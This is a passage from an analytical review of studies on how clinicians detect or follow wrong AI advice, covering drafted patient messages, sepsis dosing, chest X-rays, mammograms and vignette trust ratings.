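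In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used no more than 20% of the drafts on average. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a similar figure for a ten-month study of more than 55,000 messages. But in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases. They wrote faster when they did, but spent longer reading first, so the total time was about the same.

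The low use of drafts in the pilots affects how far Biro's result applies to real clinics. Doctors in the simulation had a draft to review for every message, whereas those in the pilots could reject a draft at a glance and write their own reply. If clinicians mostly reject the bad drafts, fewer errors will reach patients than the simulation suggests. But a count of rejected drafts doesn't show whether clinicians rejected the right ones, and they may keep a polite, well-organised draft that has a dangerous omission.

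In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) studied how much editing AI drafts would need. They gathered 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians, trained AI models on about 144,000 of them, and tested the models on sets of 100 to 300 messages. Another AI model then compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. No clinician edited the drafts for this comparison, and the hospital network did not allow the models to be used on live messages.

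The best drafts, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained about 43% of what the clinician had written, but only about 20% of each draft matched the clinician's reply. From these two figures, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%, compared with 24% if another clinician's reply were used as the draft. Most of the editing therefore can't be attributed to AI errors, since clinicians also differ widely in what they write.

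The drafts rarely asked the patient anything. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while three small models without special training or instructions did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. A prompt that described the elements of a good reply raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%, so developers can fix part of the problem before a doctor sees the draft.

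Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example of an AI draft that left out a question. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, and the draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Dartmouth also warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch, but the researchers have not yet measured this.

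The amount of editing is a poor measure of whether doctors catch errors. A doctor may rewrite most of a correct draft because she prefers shorter messages, while a dangerous draft may need only one added question. Some of the doctors in Biro's experiment edited the flawed drafts but sent them with the errors still in, so a hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have misjudged those doctors as careful.

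## Drug dosing in intensive care with AI explanations

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It often causes low blood pressure, which doctors in intensive care units (ICUs) treat with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient.

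Researchers at Imperial College London used this dosing problem to compare doctors' usefulness ratings with their behaviour. Their work builds on the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 ICU patients with sepsis. For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, the system uses data such as vital signs and blood tests to assign the patient to one of 750 states. It then recommends the doses of fluid and vasopressor that it estimates will give patients in that state the best chance of survival.

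Developers often add explanations to AI dosing advice in the hope that a doctor shown a dangerous dose will read the system's reasons, notice that they don't fit the patient and reject the dose. Many papers never test whether this happens. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) closely examined 274 healthcare papers and excluded 84 because they included no study with users, and another 39 because they didn't evaluate the explanation.

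### Doses with and without explanations

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 ICU doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer. The first four were for practice. For each case, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

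- The doctor saw only the patient's data.
- The doctor also saw a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- The doctor saw the AI Clinician's recommended doses instead of the chart.
- The doctor saw the AI's doses and an explanation, which listed the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's assigned state.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the dose from what doctors prescribed with the patient's data alone.

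| Information added | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant in both AI conditions but not when doctors saw their peers' doses. The AI and the peers suggested different doses, so this doesn't show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues. The figures also count increases and decreases alike, so ordinary variation between doctors may account for part of them.

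Adding an explanation made almost no difference, possibly because it covered only half of the AI's reasoning. The five measurements showed why the system had put the patient in a particular state, but not why a certain dose was best for patients in that state. Some doctors also said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. One possibility Nagendran and colleagues suggest is that the recommendation alone had already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded.

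### Attitudes, usefulness ratings and adherence

Before the experiment, the doctors answered four questions about their attitude to AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score. They compared this score with the distance between each dose the doctor prescribed and the dose the AI recommended. The correlation was −0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for vasopressor. The negative sign means doctors who were keener on AI stayed slightly closer to its advice. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and attitude accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in distance.

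However, these correlations may understate how much doctors' attitudes matter. The published p-values imply that the researchers treated about 516 prescriptions as independent, although only 86 doctors wrote them. The distance from the AI's dose also depends heavily on the patient, which hides differences between doctors. If, for example, stable differences between doctors accounted for a tenth of the variation, a correlation of −0.078 across prescriptions would correspond to about −0.25 across doctors. That would still be too weak to predict from a questionnaire which doctors will follow the AI.

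After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. The ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the AI's doses when it gave an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on using self-reports to evaluate explanations.

On average, though, the doctors' ratings were about right. The doctors rated the explanations as not very useful, and the explanations had almost no effect on their doses. But the ratings didn't show which doctors followed the explained advice most closely.

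Even sincere usefulness ratings might not correlate with adherence to the AI's advice. Suppose the AI recommends a large dose of fluid and lists low blood pressure as a reason. One doctor agrees that the blood pressure is too low and gives the dose. Another knows that the reading came from a faulty cuff, so she can tell from the explanation that the advice rests on a mistake, and she rejects it. Both doctors could reasonably give the explanation a 5 for usefulness.

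The experiment measures how far the AI's advice influences doctors' prescriptions, not whether they catch its errors. Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so when a doctor moves her dose towards the AI's, we can't tell whether she is correcting her own mistake or adopting one the AI made.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a separate team in the United States (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) also found that explanations changed ratings more than decisions. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and had 24 ICU clinicians treat four patients while thinking aloud. The team chose moments when the AI disagreed with the treatment doctors had most often given. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI and the second with only the AI's recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements behind the recommendation, and for the fourth, a comparison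 of five possible treatments.

Clinicians' usefulness ratings were 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with the plain recommendation. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time regardless of how its advice was presented, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the advice. With only 24 decisions per condition, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect on agreement. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so the ratings may have risen because clinicians were becoming more familiar with the tool.

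The clinicians' comments showed that the AI influenced them in ways that a count of full agreement missed. Of the 24 clinicians, 12 accepted parts of the advice, for example by following the recommendation on fluid but not on vasopressors, or by agreeing with a dose but waiting to see whether the patient needed it. They rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 among the rest. Usefulness ratings may therefore reflect how much clinicians engage with advice, even when they poorly predict whether clinicians adopt it in full.

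### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial tested whether 38 ICU physicians would catch dangerous dosing advice from an AI. For this they needed doses that nearly all specialists would consider wrong. The physicians worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses, then saw the AI's recommendation with four explanations on a large screen and could change the prescription.

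The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and gave each physician four safe and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. At the end of each case, the physicians said whether they would stop the AI's doses if the patient were about to receive them automatically.

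The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). If stopping a dose counts as rejecting it, these are their error detection and false rejection rates. The false rejection rate may overstate their mistakes, because a safe dose isn't necessarily the best one and a physician could have had a good reason to prefer another. It still matters in practice, where dangerous advice may be much rarer than in the simulation. If 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians kept stopping advice at the same rates, about 35 of every 36 recommendations they stopped would be safe.

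The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe advice, 92%, which also includes physicians who didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague probably would have caught most of these errors. But physicians asked for help in 57% of cases with unsafe advice, 36% of cases with safe advice and 40% of cases before they had seen any advice, so a request didn't necessarily mean they had spotted an error. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that relies on these requests to catch errors needs a senior doctor to be available.

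These physicians did far better than the primary care doctors in Biro's experiment, who missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages. But the simulation made errors easier to catch. The physicians had already chosen their own doses, so they could easily compare them with the AI's. They had no time pressure, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop the advice. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet evaluated the AI prospectively, on new patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses they used may have inflated the detection rate.

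In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to reverse the physician's decision on whether to stop the AI. Only 2 of the 38 physicians changed their decision, both of them junior physicians who switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it.

Festor and colleagues asked the physicians to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after each recommendation. These ratings could have been used to test directly whether confidence fell when the advice was dangerous, or whether more confident physicians missed more errors, but the published results include neither comparison.

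### The influence of advice on the final dose

A physician who refuses to let the AI give its own dose may still adjust hers because of it. The researchers measured this with a formula from earlier research on advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

An influence score of 0 means the physician ignored the AI's advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose she first prescribes 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute, the AI recommends 0.50, and she settles on 0.20. The influence score is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.25. Her prescribed dose doubled, although she moved only a quarter of the way towards the AI's recommendation.

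The score depends on both how much the physician changed the dose and how far the advice was from her first dose. If the AI had recommended 0.20 and she had adopted it, her influence score would have been 1, although the patient would have received the same dose. The score is undefined when the physician's first dose matches the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. It is negative when she moves away from the advice.

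In the simulation, physicians stopped unsafe advice far more often than safe advice, but the influence score did not differ significantly between the two. On average, they changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. They changed fluid doses less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml per hour compared with 80. So physicians can recognise that a dose is dangerous and still let it affect their prescription. However, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected the dose before it reached a patient.

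*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) also measured how far the final prescription was from the AI's dose. It analysed 19 physicians from the same simulation, so its results are not independent evidence that doctors reject unsafe advice.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from recommended fluid (ml per hour) | 171 | 155 |
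| Distance from recommended vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Final vasopressor doses were further from unsafe advice than from safe advice, but this is not clear evidence that physicians rejected the unsafe advice. Unsafe doses were extreme by design, so a physician who ignored every recommendation would also have ended up further from them. The physician in the worked example doubled her own dose and finished 0.30 away from the AI's. Final fluid doses were about as far from safe advice as from unsafe advice. This doesn't necessarily mean physicians missed dangerous fluid doses, since some unsafe recommendations were extreme for only one of the two drugs.

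### Eye-tracking as a check on usefulness ratings

The 19 physicians wore glasses that tracked where they looked. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one place, as a measure of attention. The AI screen received an average of 704 fixations when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe, an increase of about 37%. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Festor and colleagues found that physicians did not look back significantly more at the monitor or the patient's chart after unsafe advice. The physicians may have recognised the danger by comparing the AI's dose with the one they had just worked out.

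The explanations averaged 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This increase of about 25% was not statistically significant, but the researchers later calculated that they had too few participants to detect such a difference reliably. Physicians may therefore have studied the explanations somewhat more when the advice was unsafe.

However, they had little to gain from doing so, because the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good explanation would have helped physicians reject a bad dose. Nagendran and colleagues cite other research that gives reason to doubt it would. In one experiment with people who weren't clinicians, explanations made advice more influential regardless of their quality. In another, explanations didn't stop clinicians from following deliberately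 poor recommendations about antidepressants.

After the simulation, the physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings did not correlate with the number of gaze fixations for any of the four explanation types. Nagendran and colleagues therefore argue that self-reports alone miss important aspects of how physicians interact with an AI.

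That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. With 19 people, the study could have missed even a fairly strong correlation. The four explanations also appeared on the screen together, so a physician could have looked at one while searching for another, and it is unclear how much attention each would have received alone.

A useful explanation may also need only a glance. One of the four explanations was a mainly graphical ranking of the measurements behind the advice, while another used much more text to describe the three past patients who had most influenced the system. Physicians rated the past patients lowest, at 1.4 out of 4. Yet they looked at this explanation the most relative to the space it took up, about 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 3.3 times for the ranked measurements. Physicians may have looked at the past patients for longer because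 the text took longer to read, and disliked it for the same reason. In that case, the ratings and the eye-tracking would both be accurate but measure different things.

Fixations don't necessarily indicate concentration, either. People usually blink less when they concentrate, but the physicians blinked about 24 times a minute when looking at the AI's advice and explanations, compared with 12 when looking at the patient, monitor and chart. So eye-tracking can show whether a physician looked at an explanation, but not whether she understood it or used it to judge the dose.

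Explanations may encourage more checking if they direct doctors to evidence outside the AI's output. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), Han, Ouyang and colleagues had 56 medical students and doctors look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card listing which part of the X-ray to examine and what signs to look for. When the advice was wrong, those with access to the card switched their gaze between the advice and the image more often and looked at the image for longer. The ICU explanations, by contrast, mostly described the AI's calculations and gave physicians no specific sign to look for in the patient.

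## Wrong advice on chest X-rays and mammograms

Experienced radiologists often agree on what an X-ray shows, whereas the right dose for sepsis is less clear. Researchers can therefore pair the same image with a right or a wrong reading and count how often doctors accept each. Doctors can also check this advice more easily than the ICU physicians could check dosing advice, because much of the evidence is on the screen.

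### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case history and advice that listed findings and named a diagnosis. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two, and the wrong advice included plausible supporting findings.

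The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI model called "CHEST-AI" and others that it came from a radiologist named Dr. S. Johnson. They described both as performing on par with experts. Human experts had actually written all of the advice, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to an AI label, not to the output of a real AI.

For each patient, the doctors rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The researchers combined the four answers into one quality rating. Because the doctors rated the advice for each patient separately, the researchers could see whether ratings fell when the advice was wrong. Biro's survey of primary care doctors couldn't show this because it asked about all the drafts at once.

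Radiologists rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice, and the other physicians rated it about 0.4 points lower, but both groups still accepted much of it. Of the 138 radiologists, 39 rejected both wrong diagnoses, 61 rejected one and 38 rejected neither, so they caught 139 of 276 errors. The other physicians caught 96 of 254.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in quality rating when advice was wrong | 1.0 | 0.4 |
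| Error detection rate | 50% | 38% |
| False rejection rate | about 10% | about 25% |

The false rejection rates follow from the fall in accuracy with wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists were 40.10% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.53%. These figures must be percentage points to fit the paper's other results. The physicians outside radiology therefore rejected more of the right advice than the radiologists did, and less of the wrong advice.

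The scoring was also lenient, because doctors who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever alternative they gave. Some patients whose doctors caught the error may therefore still have received a wrong diagnosis.

Doctors sometimes followed wrong advice even though they rated it lower on average, but the lower average may come mainly from the doctors who weren't misled. Suppose the radiologists who caught an error rated that advice 2 points below their usual rating, and those who missed it gave their usual rating. Since radiologists caught half of the errors, the average would fall by 1 point, as it did in the experiment, even though the misled radiologists had no doubts. The published results don't separate ratings of wrong advice by whether the doctor followed it, so we can't tell how close this is to what happened.

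Quality ratings also rose with doctors' confidence in their final diagnosis. The correlation was 0.43 across all readings by radiologists, and it was also statistically significant in the other group. This is unsurprising, because one of the four questions used for the rating was whether the doctor agreed with the findings, and agreement tends to make people more confident even when the advice is wrong.

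Both groups were more confident when their diagnosis was right than when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues conclude that doctors felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice, and suggest that a tool could build on these doubts by displaying its own uncertainty. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because doctors also made wrong diagnoses by rejecting right advice. At the rates in the table, such rejections account for slightly more than half of the wrong diagnoses by doctors outside radiology. Some of the lower confidence may therefore have been doubt about diagnoses the doctors had come up with themselves.

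The clearest mismatch between ratings and behaviour involved the label on the advice. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on how accurate their diagnoses were. Differences in skill between sceptical radiologists and others don't explain this, because the researchers assigned the labels and the advice was otherwise the same. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists might have concluded that their scepticism would protect patients from an AI's mistakes, but it made no detectable difference in the experiment.

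Gaube and colleagues call doctors who rejected neither wrong diagnosis "susceptible", which describes 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. But each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses, so luck could explain most of these failures. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, 25% of them would miss both. If each of the other physicians had a 38% chance, about 39% would miss both. The results are therefore little evidence of a distinct type of doctor who falls for bad advice. None of the traits the researchers measured, including attitude to AI, predicted which doctors were susceptible.

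Wrong advice was also especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality lay in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. A doctor who doesn't think to look there will see nothing that contradicts the advice.

### Mammograms and a simulated AI

Radiologists sort mammograms into Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) categories, which range from normal to highly suspicious and help determine the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to routine screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

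| Experience | Number of radiologists | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well. Anyone who tested the system only on mammograms it got right would have concluded that it made beginners as good as experts.

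The AI suggested the right category for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the radiologists' accuracy in the table held across those 40, the inexperienced group got about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%. On that estimate, the very experienced group did only slightly better than the AI alone. The inexperienced group did worse because they rejected some of its right suggestions and caught few of its wrong ones.

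The wrong suggestions influenced inexperienced radiologists most when the AI exaggerated the danger. When it suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the paper's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Such mistakes can lead to unnecessary tests and biopsies, which are less serious than a missed cancer but can still harm patients.

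Self-confidence and trust also differed with experience. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. They were also less confident in their BI-RADS ratings than the other two groups, and Dratsch and colleagues think this may have made them more likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions.

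Following the AI was sensible given those beliefs, but the beliefs were mistaken, since the AI was right for only 38 of the 50 mammograms (76%). The groups differed in knowledge as well as confidence, so comparing them can't show whether low confidence caused anyone to follow bad advice. To test that, researchers would need to compare radiologists of similar skill who differed in confidence.

A larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The fall from about 80% to 20% is the difference between accuracy with right suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones, so part of it may be because the right suggestions helped. If inexperienced readers would have got 50% right unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. A radiologist who chose a wrong category also didn't necessarily follow the AI,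 because she could have rejected its suggestion and chosen a different wrong category.

A more recent experiment included readings without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 false negatives (cancers the AI missed) and 14 false positives. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. These are errors of omission, and the comparison with readings without AI shows that readers missed cancers they could have found.

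The readers also looked less often and for less time at cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. This suggests that they did not search these images properly, rather than that they saw the cancer and deferred to the AI. If so, a trust rating collected afterwards would be of little help.

The conference abstract *Automation bias in action* (2026) recommends considering the harm from false negatives when setting the threshold at which an AI flags an image. With a lower threshold, the AI would miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

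### Changes in residents' confidence

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used a commercial AI and planted no errors. Ten radiology residents in Romania, with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, read mammograms of 223 breasts, gave each breast a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. At least four weeks later, they reviewed the same images with the AI's output and their own first answers, and could change either the category or the confidence rating.

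The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings and the category in 9.7%. Their confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Residents thus became noticeably more confident but not noticeably better at choosing the exact category. When they changed a category, they moved closer to the experts' choice 131 times and further from it 80 times. They did improve at the most important decision, whether to place a breast in category 4 or 5, which usually means considering a biopsy. Among breasts that the experts placed in those categories, the share that residents also placed there rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms.

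The study can't show how much of the improvement or the extra confidence came from the AI. The residents were also looking at each image for a second time, after four more weeks of training, with their earlier answers in front of them, and any of these could have changed their minds. Isolating the AI's effect would require a comparison group that did everything the same except see the AI's output. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a group had changed the category in 6% of readings and confidence in 12%. The AI would then account for only 3.7 and 7.2 percentage points of the changes.

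Some of the results suggest that the AI influenced the residents. When it found nothing, residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it reported high suspicion, they raised the category 63 times and lowered it 3 times. But this pattern could partly arise without AI, because a resident who gives a normal breast too high a category is likely to lower it on a second look, and the AI will often have found nothing in that breast.

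The residents also gave reasons for their changes, choosing from three options: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, or "other/unclear". They chose the second in 83.4% of the cases where only their confidence changed. This is not strong evidence of misplaced trust, since a resident who felt surer simply because the AI agreed with her had no better option.

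Residents changed their answers most often when they had been unsure. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence of 2 but only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. This pattern is useful if the low-confidence readings are the ones that need correcting. But confidence tracked accuracy only weakly in the experiments on unaided diagnosis, so residents probably felt sure about some of the readings that most needed a change.

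### Switching and trust among radiographers

Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Their AI had done well in laboratory tests but poorly on images from a hospital, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. It also gave no reliable warning of its mistakes, and in one case it called an abnormal examination normal with 99.3% confidence.

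Each participant received three randomly assigned examinations. They first judged the images alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. After seeing the diagnosis, students reported changing their minds in 32.7% of responses and qualified radiographers in 19.3%.

| AI's diagnosis | Students, before and after AI | Qualified radiographers, before and after AI |
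|---|---|---|
| Right | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |
| Wrong | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Both groups became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants had initially been more accurate on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so they knew enough to correct many of its mistakes, but some gave up right answers instead.

The size of the gains is uncertain. Participants judged one image at a time before getting the AI's help, but judged the whole examination once they saw its diagnosis. By then they had seen the bone from several angles, which would probably have improved their accuracy even without the AI. More than 40% took part on a mobile phone, which may explain why their unaided accuracy was only slightly above 50%.

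Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Rainey and colleagues read this as a sign that participants knew the AI could be wrong. That is fair in one respect, because nobody told participants the right answers, so they had to form that impression themselves. But 16 of the 94 participants gave no final rating, and their views may have differed from the others' from the start. Participants may also have begun by rating AI in general and ended by rating this system.

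A general loss of trust doesn't help anyone tell wrong diagnoses from right ones. The participants rated their trust after each examination, but the published averages combine right and wrong diagnoses, so they don't show whether participants trusted the AI less when it was wrong. Researchers have made that comparison in experiments with written cases and autism assessments.

### Protection from experience

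Another mammography study examined the role of experience, using a mixture of real and altered AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw an altered suggestion before making a decision, they followed it 36.1% of the time.

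More experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in all four of the experiments that compared them with less experienced ones.

| Experiment and measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues: wrong advice rejected | 38% | 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: right category despite wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Rainey and colleagues: accuracy lost when AI was wrong | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |
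| AuntMinnieEurope: wrong advice followed | 41.7% | 30.0% |

Several of these comparisons are weak on their own. Dratsch's experiment included five very experienced radiologists and Pesapane's included two, and the difference in accuracy between Rainey's groups when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant. Gaube's comparison is larger, but it is between two specialties rather than between beginners and veterans in the same one. Still, four results point in the same direction, so expertise probably helps.

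Experience doesn't help enough to make review reliable. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study had been reading mammograms for almost 11 years on average, and they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Dratsch was surprised that the AI's judgement had affected even them, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

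Experts might resist wrong advice because they know more about the images or because they trust the AI less. Gaube's results support the first explanation. Radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice with that label than the same advice labelled as a colleague's. They were better than other physicians at telling right advice from wrong, in both their ratings and their diagnoses. If knowledge is the reason, teaching junior doctors to read the images will help them more than warning them to be sceptical of AI.

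Having radiologists read the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice did little to reduce errors in Pesapane's study. When they saw altered advice only after their own first reading, they wrongly revised their answer in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed altered advice that came first. Both rates were roughly half as high with heatmaps, but the heatmap session came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In Rainey's study, by contrast, heatmaps made participants less accurate on abnormal X-rays.

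### Simulated errors and isolated images

Researchers who simulate an AI can choose when it is wrong, so Gaube and Dratsch could measure the effect of errors with so few images. But they also choose what the errors look like. Gaube's team wrote false findings to make each wrong diagnosis convincing, and Pesapane's team changed the AI's suggestion by a single category. A real AI may make stranger mistakes that are easier to notice, or it may miss a cancer and give the clinician nothing to question.

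Errors were also far more common than they should be in a clinic. The advice was wrong in 25% of Gaube's cases, 30% of Dratsch's last 40 and 43% of Rainey's examinations. As with the drafted messages, doctors might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. But they would also have much less bad advice to catch, and a good AI may help patients even if radiologists miss most of its mistakes.

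The best evidence for that benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These results are compatible with Dratsch's because MASAI measured how well radiologists and a real AI screened together, while Dratsch measured what radiologists did when a simulated AI was wrong.

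Reading an image in an experiment also leaves out much of a radiologist's work. The residents in Cîrlig's study had no clinical information or earlier reports. In a clinic, a radiologist who doubts the AI can compare the image with last year's, ask a colleague or recommend an ultrasound, and any of these might expose an error she would have missed in an experiment. She may also be interrupted or have many other images to read, which could make her more likely to accept the AI's answer.

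Clinicians can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision about the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A study that scored only the category would have counted these cases as AI errors the residents had resisted.

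## Trust rated case by case in vignettes and autism assessments

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded how clinicians rated their trust in each piece of advice and whether they accepted it. They gave 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians 21 vignettes each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

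Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was correct. They won 10 points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 otherwise.

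### Lower trust and frequent acceptance

Trust was 0.77 points lower on average when the advice was wrong, but participants still accepted half of the wrong advice.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 568 | 112 |
| Wrong advice | 374 | 374 |

The error detection rate was therefore 50% and the false rejection rate 16.5%. About 66% of all decisions were right, compared with 48% if participants had accepted everything.

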